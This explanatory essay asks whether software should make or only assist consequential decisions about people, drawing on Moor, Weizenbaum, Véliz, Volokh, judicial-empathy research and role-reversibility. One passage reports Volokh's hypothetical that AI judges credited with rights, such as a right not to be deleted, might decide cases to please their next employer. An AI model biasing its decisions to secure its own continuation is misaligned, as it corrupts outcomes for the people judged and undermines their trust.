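# Should machines decide about people, or only help people decide?

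## What separates a machine that helps decide from one that decides?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people would otherwise make unaided, or to help people make them. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested, and lenders use it to grant or refuse credit. Welfare offices, hospitals and employers use it too. In some of these systems an official receives a number from the software and then decides, while in others the software's decision takes effect before any official sees the case. People disagree about how much of this work software should do, especially whether decisions that change someone's life should stay with beings who share human experience.

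The disagreement is about consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a particular person that affect their liberty, health, income, family, work or legal rights. An official who finds that a claimant can walk too far to qualify for a disability benefit makes such a decision. A parliament that sets the benefit's rate does not, because it affects many people without judging any of them individually. A streaming service's guess about which film someone will like is about a particular person, but it isn't consequential, because a bad guess wastes an evening at most.

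The range runs from machine-assisted to machine-made decisions. In a machine-assisted decision, software informs, ranks or drafts, and a person with real power to disagree decides. A machine-made decision takes effect without a person judging the case, even if a person's name is on it. Some prescriptions in Utah already carry a person's name even though no person judged the case.

### Moor's distinctions

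Much of the useful vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, who developed it when a checkers program was still a leading example of machine decision-making. Moor began *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) with the objection that computers cannot make decisions at all, in which case there would be no computer decisions to forbid.

In reply, Moor distinguished two senses of "making a decision". The narrow sense is arriving at a choice, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. The broad sense also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and choosing on that basis. The objector grants that a computer can decide in the narrow sense, as even a tossed coin does, but denies that it can decide in the broad sense. Moor pointed to Arthur Samuel's checkers program as one that carried out the whole process. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each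 resulting position with a weighted formula, and adjusted the weights over many games until it beat a human champion. Moor also thought that deciding need not be conscious, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

The distinction also applies to a case Moor did not pursue, in which software does nearly all of the broad process and leaves the narrow act to a person. An official who signs a decision that software has researched, weighed and written has arrived at it, in the card-trick sense, but may have done little more. It is then true, in different senses, that the official decided and that the software did.

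Moor next distinguishes the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the authority to make them, and that authority comes from an election. The fact that people use computers to decide doesn't show that computers never decide. Voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. People grant the power to decide, and they can give it to a machine with very little ability or withhold it from a highly capable one.

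According to Moor, a machine's record of past decisions and the reasons given for them are both evidence of whether it has the ability to decide. Which counts for more depends on the decision. Under clear standards, every decision is plainly right or wrong. People judge a bettor on horses, for example, by how often the bets win, not by how well the bettor explains them. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions can't be scored this way, so the reasons become more important. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can read and judge the professor's reasons for individual grades. Moor's machine example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could report which rules had led to its advice. Experts disagreed about some of the right treatments, so its advice could not always be scored as right or wrong.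 In an early evaluation, they found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Consequential decisions often mix questions that have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a released defendant is arrested again within two years, with questions that don't, such as whether the same defendant deserves prison.

Moor also warned about the phrase "the computer says so". He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only worked out which 20% of the staff had the least seniority. Managers had decided on the layoff and were using a sorting program to avoid responsibility for it. The reverse also happens, when a person signs off on a software decision without considering it. In both cases, an outsider can't tell from the official account who made the judgment.

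### The steps from help to replacement

There are several stopping points between a search tool and a machine that acts alone. A welfare office, for example, might give its software a little more to do each year in handling claims for disability benefits.

1. *Supplying facts.* The software fetches the claimant's medical records and payment history. The official reads them, weighs them and decides. The software affects the result only through what it finds and what it misses.
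2. *Scoring.* The software boils the file down to a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as making a false claim. The official decides how much the number is worth and can ignore it.
3. *Ranking a queue.* The software puts the claims in order. The official still judges every claim they open, but no longer chooses which to open first or, when time is short, which to open at all.
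4. *Drafting.* The software writes a decision with reasons. The official can rewrite it or throw it away, but starts from a ready-made account of the facts and has to notice what that account leaves out.
5. *Proposing a default.* The software proposes an outcome, and the official either gives sign-off, which is approval of what a machine has proposed, or overrides it. Approval usually takes a click. An override takes a reason, and often some extra work.
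6. *Deciding alone.* The outcome takes effect at once. People wrote the rules and set the thresholds, and they may audit a sample or hear an appeal, but nobody judges this claim before the claimant has to live with the answer.

Formally, a machine replaces the official only at the last step, but in practice it does so whenever the official loses real power to disagree with it. This can happen at an earlier step if the office allows only a minute per file or questions every override. Whether people at the fifth step actually correct the machine is an empirical question.

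The list is also a poor guide to how much the outcome depends on the software. Ranking is the third step, well before drafting, yet a ranking can settle a case more completely than any draft.

### When the screen is the decision

Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Software scores the applications and passes the 15 with the highest scores to a manager, who reads them carefully, interviews five people and hires one. The software decided the outcome for the other 285 applicants, because it rejected them before anyone read their applications. Yet the employer can truthfully report that a human made the hiring decision, and everyone involved would describe the procedure as machine-assisted.

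In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, Strydom (2026) gives the example of a law firm in New Zealand, where an employee generally has 90 days to raise a grievance with an employer. Someone dismissed from a job 80 days ago calls the firm and reaches its AI intake assistant, which applies the firm's criteria and finds that the caller is not a fit. No lawyer ever learns of the call, and the time limit expires ten days later. The vendor whose product prompted the article had maintained that its assistant applies criteria without deciding whether anyone has a case. Strydom, who advises employers on AI governance, replies that the assistant makes that decision, earlier and more quietly, when it turns the caller away.

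Screening mistakes are also harder to catch when the software rejects a strong case, because nobody sees it, whereas a lawyer will see a weak case that gets through and can correct the mistake. This harms the applicant and also weakens the evidence about the tool. Moor's first test of ability was the record, but a screening tool's record lacks outcomes for the people it rejected, so the employer never learns how the other 285 would have done. Strydom's remedy is to log everything and audit a sample weighted towards the rejections. He would also send certain cases to a person automatically, such as any that mention a dismissal or a deadline. The tool would not control this trigger, because a tool that hands over cases only when it detects its own limits controls its own supervision.

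### Three current arrangements

The American Arbitration Association is a not-for-profit body that administers disputes the parties have agreed to take to an arbitrator instead of a court. In September 2025, the association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes argued through documents, without a hearing. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The software evaluates the merits of each claim, recommends an outcome and drafts the award.

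The service opened in November for two-party cases in which both parties opt in. As AAA-ICDR (2025) described it at the launch, people check the software's work at two points. First, the parties confirm that the software has understood their submissions, so a contractor whose claim has been garbled can correct the error before the software weighs the case. At the end, a human arbitrator reviews the result, revises it if necessary, and authorises the award.

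In Moor's terms, the software carries out most of the process in the broad sense, and the human keeps the power. Many of these disputes are between companies, so they are borderline cases of decisions about people, though a small builder's income can depend on one. Because the standards are fuzzy, the reasons matter, and the arbitrator can read them. Two arbitration lawyers, Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, writing in Law360 (2025), stress that the human stays responsible for the decision and its reasoning. They also cite the association's own estimate of the savings, starting at around 20 to 25% of the time and 35% of the cost. They expect losing parties to contest awards on the ground that the arbitrator did not exercise independent judgement. A court will find it harder to establish what the arbitrator did before signing than to check the signature.

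Utah's arrangement is designed to move along the steps. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review), the state let Nolla Health begin a pilot on October 5, 2026 in which an app prescribes acne treatments, the first of its kind to issue initial prescriptions. The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), runs for twelve months and expressly withholds state endorsement of the technology. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history. The app grades the acne, checks the grade against the history, picks from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

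Physicians check this work in three stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription in advance until the app has treated 100 people. The app then prescribes for another 400 on its own, and a physician reviews those prescriptions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a sample of at least 10%. HealthDay reports weekly reviews in the middle stage and monthly samples in the last, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from a local radio station, reports daily reviews and then weekly samples. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm summary, adds that to move to the next stage, the app must also agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a patient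 it should have sent straight to a physician.

If the app meets those targets, patients 100 and 101 may have the same skin and history and get the same gel from the same software, but patient 100 receives a machine-assisted decision and patient 101 a machine-made one. The app is no more capable when it treats patient 101, but it has more power. A physician who reads the second prescription some days later can warn the patient and improve the next prescription, but the pharmacy may already have handed over the gel. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, as Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times, although no person writes it. The pharmacy record does mark it as AI-initiated, according to Holland & Knight.

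The targets are a sensible use of Moor's first kind of evidence, but they measure agreement with physicians rather than whether patients' skin improved. Acne creams are a low-risk place to try this, since the most likely harms are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, nevertheless objected that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, and doubted that they could meet the standards required of human doctors.

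The last arrangement is so far only a design. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding which households get humanitarian aid first when there is too little for all of them. Its governing rule is that the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. The software ranks households and plans within a budget. A person makes the judgments, sets the weights of the criteria, can veto, and can ask why a household is ranked where it is. Nowak has tested the model on a synthetic population but has not yet trained it on real data.

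The rule answers Strydom's complaint, because the software never removes a household from view. How much protection it gives depends on how far down the queue the aid reaches. Nowak reports that humanitarian appeals in 2025 raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. With money for about a quarter of the need, a household near the bottom of the queue may get nothing even though neither the software nor an official refused it. For the rule to work, the reviewer has to look at the bottom of the queue as well as the top and be free to move people up.

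### Three claims

People who argue over arrangements like these are defending one of three positions.

*Machines should not decide.* On this view, some consequential decisions belong to people however well software performs. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held this about judges and psychiatrists, and Moor was partly answering him. A machine's good track record cannot by itself refute the view. Its defenders have to identify what a machine lacks, or how it wrongs the person judged, and show that this outweighs better results.

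*Machines should assist.* Software may search, score, rank, draft and propose, as long as a person with real power to decide differently makes the decision. Nowak's rule and the AI arbitrator both rest on this position. It is the most comfortable position, but it also depends most on how people actually behave, since it fails if the people in charge approve whatever the machine proposes.

*Machines may decide.* If software does the job better, people may give it the power to decide, one type of case at a time. Moor came close to this view. He considered banning computers from decisions that humans want to make, that humans make better, or that humans cannot override, and he found exceptions to each ban. He imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduced deaths, with accidents soaring whenever passengers took over, and thought the case for removing the passengers' override would be persuasive.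 The one kind of decision he reserved for people was the choice of our basic goals and values and the priorities among them. Because nobody can sue a computer, he also gave people a continuing duty to ask what a given machine is competent to do, what evidence shows this, and why it is better to use the machine than a person.

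## Must a judge of people have felt what people feel?

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which Moor was partly answering, Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be correct. He still thought people should not give computers such tasks, because a computer would reach its verdicts "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

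Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a forerunner of today's chatbots that he wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It troubled him that people who used it believed it was intelligent. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, also traces Weizenbaum's thinking to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had complained that government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

Weizenbaum gave more than one account of what was wrong with the bases of a computer's decisions. In passages collected in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he wrote that a computer's decision is a calculation that could have come out only one way, so "judgment" is the wrong word for it. He also wrote that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people should not yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. That "yet" fits poorly with his phrase "always and necessarily", which rules out every future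 machine, because engineers might some day supply the wisdom that computers lacked in 1976. To rule out every future machine, he needed something that people have and no machine could acquire. He came closest to naming it when he wrote that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to authentic human concerns.

Moor took this to mean that computers are outsiders to human life, as a traveller can be an outsider to another culture. He replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from elsewhere may make better medical decisions for an isolated tribe than anyone in it, and a computer may be very good at treating infections though it never has one. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never said what he meant by "bases". If he meant the computer's internal workings, people routinely trust other people without inspecting theirs. If he meant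 the reasons a computer could give, people can judge those, and Moor could imagine excellent ones, including a superb philosophical theory of justice.

Moor's physician is a weaker example than it looks. The physician doesn't share the tribe's customs, but has been ill and knows what it is like to be afraid. A computer would lack those experiences too. The choice of an antibiotic is also mostly a question about bacteria. When the question is about the patient, such as whether someone who is dying should go through another month of painful treatment, it is less obvious that more information is all an outsider needs.

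### Two arguments from experience

Suppose a woman loses her housing benefit because she missed an interview. An official can restore it if she had a good reason. She explains that she was so ashamed of her debts that she had stopped opening her post and never saw the appointment letter. Nobody doubts the facts, but the official has to decide whether shame of that kind is a good reason.

One argument against giving this decision to a machine is about knowledge.

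1. To decide such a case well, a judge has to know how shame, fear or pain weighs on a person.
2. Nobody can know this without having felt something like it.
3. Machines have felt nothing.
4. So machines cannot decide such cases well.
5. People should not leave consequential decisions to a judge that cannot decide them well.
6. So people should not leave such cases to machines.

The other is about caring.

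1. A judge should decide such a case partly out of concern for what happens to the woman.
2. Only a being that can feel can have that concern.
3. Machines cannot feel.
4. So a machine may know all about shame, and may reach the right result, but never out of concern for her.
5. Consequential decisions should come from a judge who is capable of that concern.
6. So they should not come from machines.

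If the argument from knowledge is sound, an unfeeling judge will misjudge some cases, and anyone who looks hard enough should be able to find the mistakes. The argument from caring could be sound even if the judge made no mistakes, so its defenders have to explain why concern matters when the result would be the same without it. They can say that a judge who doesn't care will do well on familiar cases and badly on strange ones, which makes the dispute about results again. Or they can say that an official owes the woman more than a correct result, which is a different argument about how a decision can wrong someone.

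### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) defends the second premise of both arguments. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and kill people without feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in one respect, because they help determine who gets hired, sacked or jailed and feel nothing about it.

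In her view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain, though not the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour, and someone who has never been destitute can draw on lesser suffering to form some idea of what poverty is like. When people consider doing something, they picture what would happen to others and flinch or feel glad, and this reaction guides them. An algorithm has nothing comparable, since its "values" are at most items on a list, each perhaps with a number for its importance.

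Véliz's account of caring follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without a sentiment. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The shopper's aching arms would give a person a reason to help, but they only trigger an instruction in the robot. She also discusses psychopaths, who can report what other people think is wrong without any conviction of their own. Since psychopaths do feel pain, although perhaps less than others, she claims only that feeling is necessary for moral agency, and allows that it may not be enough.

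Véliz concludes that because algorithms cannot answer for what they do, the people who design, commission and supervise them must. Someone could accept this and still let a machine decide about the housing benefit, as long as a person answers for the result. Getting from "machines are not moral agents" to "machines should not decide" requires the fifth premise of the argument from caring, which Véliz doesn't argue for.

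She does give one reason to expect worse decisions, which is that software, she says, pursues stand-ins for morality. A programmer who wants it to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and then has to add an exception for vaccinating children, and some exception will always be missing. This was a fair criticism of software that follows rules people have written one by one. It applies less well to a language model, an AI system trained on text that can read a case file and write a reasoned decision. Such a model can explain why a child's tears are no objection to a vaccination, although nobody wrote that exception for it. Experiments could test whether it would do as well with the unopened letters, for instance by varying how sympathetic the person in the case appears.

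The second premise of the argument from knowledge also covers two kinds of knowing. One is knowing how shame works: it makes people avoid the letters they most need to read, it gets worse as the letters pile up, and people seldom admit to it. A language model has been trained on more first-hand descriptions of this than any official could read. The other is knowing what shame feels like. The official needs the first kind to see that the woman's story is plausible and that her choice was not a free and easy one. The official may also need the second kind to judge how much the shame should excuse. But people who have felt shame disagree about that, so having felt it is not enough to settle the question.

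Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, ties feeling more closely to the body. He writes more about who should lead society, and even the universe, than about who should judge in court, but he relies on a similar premise. He argues that only a being with a central nervous system can feel pain, grief or love, and so fully appreciate what its actions do to others. Nobody can manufacture or simulate such a system, he says, because it has to grow. In his view, people know that murder is wrong because of how the thought of it feels, while a machine's ethics would rest on calculation and could reverse within "a single processing cycle".

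Stewart's account of moral knowledge doesn't explain how people tell good feelings from bad ones. Evolution also gave people the wish for revenge, and Stewart concedes that they anger too easily and can be envious and selfish. If some feelings mislead, people need something besides feeling to tell which ones to trust. His worry about sudden change is a stronger objection to using machines in courts and welfare offices. A judge's character usually changes slowly, while one software update could change thousands of decisions overnight. An authority can reduce that danger, in a way it can't with a person, by staying on one version of the software and testing each new version before using it for decisions.

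In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a distinction closer to Weizenbaum's. He called what computers do "reckoning", and kept "judgment" for thought that is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for the consequences of getting it wrong. He objected that nothing matters to existing AI systems in this way. His definition of judgment doesn't require pain or shame, so it doesn't simply separate people from machines. An official who works through a stack of files without caring about anyone in them is also reckoning. This kind of commitment has outward signs, such as going back to the file when two facts don't fit together. People can test whether a machine does that, although a sceptic will say that passing the test doesn't prove the machine is committed.

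### Empathy as part of the treatment

The argument has extra support in medicine, because a doctor's empathy can help the patient directly. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2021 that empathic AI in health care faces obstacles in principle, which better engineering would not remove. In a sentence that Stewart quotes, they compare the risk that an AI system without felt empathy will manipulate people to the risk associated with psychopathological patients.

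The answer depends largely on what "empathy" means. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, a 2024 article, distinguishes recognising what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and being concerned enough to want to help. It predicts that AI will do quite well at recognition, but says that current systems neither share feelings nor have concern for people. On this view, a chatbot that writes as if it shared a patient's grief is writing something untrue.

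Health care normally defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a 2026 research review. Saying that AI cannot be empathic because it cannot feel therefore holds it to a stronger standard than clinicians have set for themselves. The plan also cites evidence that, at least in text, people can find AI systems more empathic than human practitioners. That evidence is about how the messages come across, and it doesn't show that a system would notice when a patient was hiding something or would recommend the right treatment.

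Patients also differ over whether they would rather talk to a person or a machine. *Cautious optimism*, a 2025 study of public views on medical AI, quotes one participant who said that past trauma made some topics hard to speak about, which the study presents as a difficulty in talking to a machine. Another participant would keep certain things from a human doctor "for risk of being judged", and might tell more to a listener without feelings. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, found worries about empathy or humanness in 29 of 101 articles. It also reports the observation that not every professional is good at sensing what is wrong with a patient, and that AI might make care more consistent.

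Only part of this applies to other consequential decisions. A frightened patient may need comfort from the same person who decides on the treatment. The woman who missed her interview mainly needs her rent paid, and a correct decision will do that even if it comes in a cold letter. Even within medicine, the objection is narrower than it sounds. *Why care resists coding*, a 2026 article, stresses that AI systems lack first-person experience and cannot answer to the patient as a clinician does, but it mainly objects to AI that replaces the clinician in dealing with patients. It accepts that AI support may be compatible with ordinary care as long as clinicians remain clearly accountable.

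### Grading the judgment instead of the judge

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks people should stop asking what goes on inside the judge. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program competes with, say, ten average performers at ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing whose it is. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. It doesn't have to match the best, because a court that used it would be replacing ordinary judges.

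In Volokh's contest between a program and human judges, a panel grades written opinions by how well they convince it that the result is right. The panel can also grade for compassion, however it defines the word. Volokh answers the argument from experience by saying that people want compassionate judgments, which a judge without compassion might produce. If a blind panel finds the program's sentencing decisions wiser and kinder than a human judge's, he doesn't see why it should matter that the program has never felt anything.

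Volokh accepts that the program's opinion need not explain how the program reached its result, which many lawyers would dislike. The program would pick the result for which it could write the most persuasive opinion. Volokh thinks that human judges often do something similar, reacting to a witness or a claim first and finding their reasons afterwards.

Volokh's contest would let people test the argument from knowledge. If judges who have never felt shame go wrong about shame, a panel of people who have felt it ought to notice. But the contest still relies on human experience, because the panel has the feelings that the judge may lack. Volokh says as much when he describes opinions that persuade people "given our emotions".

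The panel can also miss some mistakes. It reads opinions, and a skilful opinion can leave out the one fact that would have changed the panel's mind. Volokh himself wants a different test for findings of fact. Comparing averages can also hide rare disasters, because a program might beat the average judge on ten test cases and then go badly wrong on a kind of case that nobody thought to include. Volokh would allow exceptions at the top of the system, where an all-human council could review a few decisions that depend on society's most important values. The housing benefit case would not be among them, although it too depends partly on values.

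### A Martian on the bench

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, concedes to Volokh that machines may one day write opinions that nobody can tell from a human judge's, but still objects to them. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can predict, word for word, the decision a human judge would write. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts the same words from patterns in earlier texts. He then supposes that people make both of them judges.

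Suppose that one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. Answering honestly, the Martian would say that the particles were arranged in such a way that a human judge would have printed this order, and the monster would cite the frequency of certain strings of letters. Neither answer is an attempt to show that Tom ought to pay. A human judge who explained a harsh sentence by saying she had missed lunch would be making the same mistake, even if it were true. The monster could replace an economist, because a market forecast can rest on correlations, but a legal decision needs reasons that are at least meant to justify it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI will decide by correlation for the foreseeable future, so the reasons it prints are never the reasons for which it decided.

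His objection gives Moor a definite meaning for "bases", namely the considerations that actually produced the verdict. It doesn't depend on whether the judge has feelings. The Martian might weep for Tom and still be unfit to judge him, because its feelings play no part in the prediction. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right, Weizenbaum was right to object to a computer's bases, but the later writers who explained the objection by a lack of experience were wrong.

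The weak point is the step from the imaginary judges to real ones. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the Martian and the monster can only predict, but we can't simply stipulate that about real software. Describing a program as a set of correlations doesn't show that it has no reasons, just as describing a human judge as an arrangement of particles doesn't show that the judge has none. A more informative test is whether the verdict depends on the reasons. If someone shows that a reason is false, or removes it from the file, the decision should change. Researchers can rerun a program on the altered file many times, while a judge who has already seen the original can't forget it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that, for all an onlooker can tell, human judges may be inventing their reasons too. He thinks people can be certain that machines do, but that certainty depends on treating real machines like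 the imaginary judges.

### Judges with daughters

The psychologist Paul Bloom disagrees with most of these writers, who assume that feeling helps a judge who has it. In *Against Empathy* (2016), which Volokh cites in support of his own view, Bloom argues that empathy favours people who are close or similar to us, and that reasoned compassion is a better guide. An official who once hid from her own bills may feel for the woman with the unopened letters, and feel much less for a man who missed his interview because he had been drinking. Because her feelings reflect her own past, she can't use them to judge which of the two had the better reason.

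Some evidence on how personal experience affects judges comes from *Identifying Judicial Empathy* (Glynn and Sen, 2015), which examined whether having a daughter changes how judges on the US Courts of Appeals vote. Parents don't choose whether a baby is a girl, so among judges with the same number of children, having a daughter is close to random. These courts also don't let judges ask for particular cases. A difference in votes is therefore probably an effect of the daughter. A study of judges' friends would be harder to interpret, because liberal judges tend to choose liberal friends.

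Glynn and Sen collected 990 civil cases about women's rights or discrimination against women, decided between June 1996 and 2002. Most were about discrimination at work. They counted a vote as feminist if it went at least partly for the woman's side, and they found family details for 224 judges. The table gives the difference between judges with at least one daughter and judges with only sons, allowing for the number of children.

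| Judges and cases | Number of judges | Difference in share of feminist or liberal votes | Clear of chance at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges, gender cases | 224 | +7 points | Yes |
| Judges with one child, gender cases | 21 | +16 points | Yes |
| Men, gender cases | 156 | +8 points | Yes |
| Women, gender cases | 26 | +5 points | No |
| Republican appointees, gender cases | 97 | +7 points | No |
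| Democratic appointees, gender cases | 85 | +4 points | No |
| All judges, cases of every kind | 189 | +4 points | No |

Seven points is a modest effect, and the margin of error is wide, from about 1 point to about 13. The average judge in the study heard 11 gender cases, so having a daughter changed less than one vote per judge over six and a half years. But the effect was nearly half the size of the gap between the parties' appointees. After allowing for other differences between judges, Republican appointees cast feminist votes 15 to 17 points less often than Democratic appointees.

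The finer comparisons are less secure. Glynn and Sen believe that Republican men account for most of the effect, but the difference between the parties could be chance, and there were too few women to say much about them. The 16-point result for judges with a single child is based on 21 people. The sexes of a judge's children may also reflect the judge's attitudes, if some couples stop having children once they have a girl and others once they have a boy. Among judges with two children, 32% of Republican appointees had no daughter, compared with 15% of Democratic appointees. Chance alone would give about 25% in each group. Glynn and Sen looked at one-child judges partly for this reason. They also point out that a general difference in attitudes should have appeared in cases of every kind, where they found no reliable effect, but they do not claim to have ruled the problem out.

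The pattern also hints at how a daughter changes a judge's votes. Having more than one daughter had no further effect, which counts against the idea that daughters lobby their fathers. Judges with daughters were no tougher in criminal cases, as they might have been if they were mainly trying to protect their daughters. Glynn and Sen favour the explanation that judges learn from their daughters. A male judge may know little about how employers treat pregnant workers until his daughter or one of her friends becomes one.

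This partly supports the argument from knowledge. The judges were experienced lawyers with full briefs from both sides, yet something in their family lives taught them what the briefs had not. But the fathers had not been pregnant or faced discrimination as women, so anything they learned was second-hand, from someone they were close to. That makes them informed outsiders of the kind Moor described. The finding also leaves open whether the daughters gave them information, which a machine might get in some other way, or made them care about information they already had.

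Bloom's side can also use this result. A woman who sued her employer in these courts had a better chance of a favourable vote if the judge had a daughter, which neither she nor the judge could control. Such variation between decisions on similar cases is called noise. The study also doesn't show that judges with daughters were right more often, because Glynn and Sen recorded only which side each vote favoured, and nobody has a list of the correct outcomes. Having a daughter may have corrected a blind spot or introduced a bias, and the votes would look the same either way. If a court gave every case to the same program, litigants would no longer depend on which judge they drew, but a blind spot in the program would affect all of them.

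### Whose experience?

If judges need to share the experience of the people they judge, it matters how much of it they must share. Barack Obama said during his 2007 campaign that he would choose judges with the empathy to understand what it is like to be a teenage mother, or to be poor, African-American, gay, disabled or old. No single judge has been all of these. In Glynn and Sen's sample, 91% of the judges were white and 83% were men, and their average age was about 66 by the middle of the period studied. Many of the women whose cases they heard led very different lives from theirs.

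Véliz requires only that a judge have some acquaintance with pain and pleasure. The judge can imagine the rest, although she grants that the gap to be imagined is smaller when the judge's experiences are closer to the other person's. Nearly every human judge meets that condition. But the judges in the daughters study met it before they had children. They had all felt pain and, presumably, humiliation, yet having a daughter still seems to have changed how some of them voted. So being human didn't give them all the understanding that the argument from knowledge requires.

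A stricter condition, that the judge must have lived through something like the case, would disqualify human judges from much of their work. A judge who has always been well off, for example, has probably never been afraid to open a letter about the rent. Courts deal with this by hearing witnesses and advocates, and on appeal by assigning several judges to a case, so that one may know what another doesn't. A machine could receive the same testimony, and its training data already contain accounts from far more kinds of life than any panel of judges has led. But all of its knowledge is second-hand, whereas a judge has first-hand knowledge of one life. Which of them would better judge a tenant who was afraid to open such letters probably depends on how good the accounts are, and people too ashamed to open their post are unlikely to have written many.

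Shared experience could also mean role-reversibility, the condition that the person judging could have been the one judged. This doesn't depend on what the judge has felt so far. The well-off judge has never faced eviction but could, in principle, lose everything and end up in the woman's position.

### If a machine could feel

Both arguments from experience assume that machines don't feel. Véliz thinks this is true now but might not stay true. She says robots might someday have desires and values of their own, but these would come from the capacity to feel, not from intelligence, and feeling may require something like a living body. Stewart would exclude even a conscious machine, because it would lack a nervous system that had grown. But if machines are disqualified because they cannot feel suffering, it is hard to see why one that could feel it should be disqualified for lacking such a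 nervous system. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would apply even to a machine that felt pain, since it might still decide by correlation.

Feeling would not be enough to make a machine a good judge of people. Psychopaths have feelings, but Véliz doesn't count them as full moral agents. A machine's feelings might also be about things that mean little to people. A machine that suffered when its memory was erased would not know from that what it is like for a person to owe money or be separated from their children. By Véliz's reasoning, it would be closer to human experience than a machine that felt nothing, but perhaps much further from it than the well-off judge.

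A machine that could feel would also bring problems that an unfeeling one doesn't have. A software judge is attractive partly because it wants nothing for itself. Volokh notes in passing that if AI judges became so complex that people began to credit them with rights, such as a right not to be deleted or a right to compete for interesting work, they might start deciding cases to please their next employer. Courts would then have to protect the machine's independence as they now protect a judge's, perhaps by giving it secure tenure, and Volokh's plan to replace AI judges every three years would be harder to justify. Véliz adds in a note that any moral agent is also owed moral consideration. A state that created such a judge to clear a backlog of benefit claims would have to ask whether it was entitled to make the judge do that work.

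## Must a judge be someone who could be judged in turn?

Two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that a judgment is a democratic act only if the judge and the person judged could have changed places. They call this condition role-reversibility. Even a machine that felt pain would not meet it, because the machine would never need housing benefit and no court could send it to prison for burglary. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is the lasting reason to keep machines from judging people. Most other arguments for human judges rest on mistakes that machines make and people would catch, so those arguments will weaken as machines improve. The two professors grant that machines may become more accurate and consistent than people, but their argument would still apply.

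### Both directions

A juror who convicts a man of burglary is bound by the same law and could one day stand trial under it. She is applying a limit that she and her fellow citizens have placed on themselves. The man could also have been called for jury service, so he can regard trials as something he and other citizens run together, even though others are running this one.

A judge can fail to be the defendant's equal in two ways. The first is to stand above the rule, as a monarch does. If a monarch and a fellow citizen apply the same rule to the same burglary and impose the same two years, the prisoner serves the same time, but he is obeying a superior in the monarch's case and receiving an equal's verdict in the citizen's. The second is to hold a position the defendant could never hold. The officers of a colonial court may be liable to prosecution under the code they enforce, but the people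 they try can never sit in their place. A machine judge fails in both ways, since it can't be imprisoned for burglary and the people it judges can never take its place.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also expect a judge who could be put on trial to be more likely to think "there but for the grace of God" and to take the decision seriously. This is testable, but they think role-reversibility would have value even if it didn't make decisions more accurate, because citizens who judge one another are governing themselves.

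Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's model case is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the general public, decide one case and go back to being people whom other jurors might try. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't claim that this is why juries arose, only that it explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it. A jury may well reach the same verdict as a professional judge, but they think a jury trial is still better because the people who convict are in a position to recognise the harm a conviction does.

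### Robots in the dock

None of this requires the judge to be human. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that a legal system will be ready for robot jurors and robot judges when it also has robot defendants. Frank Pasquale reviewed a draft of their article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, and quoted a line saying that jurors respond "as humans, not as officials". The published version replaces "humans" with "citizens", which fits this view.

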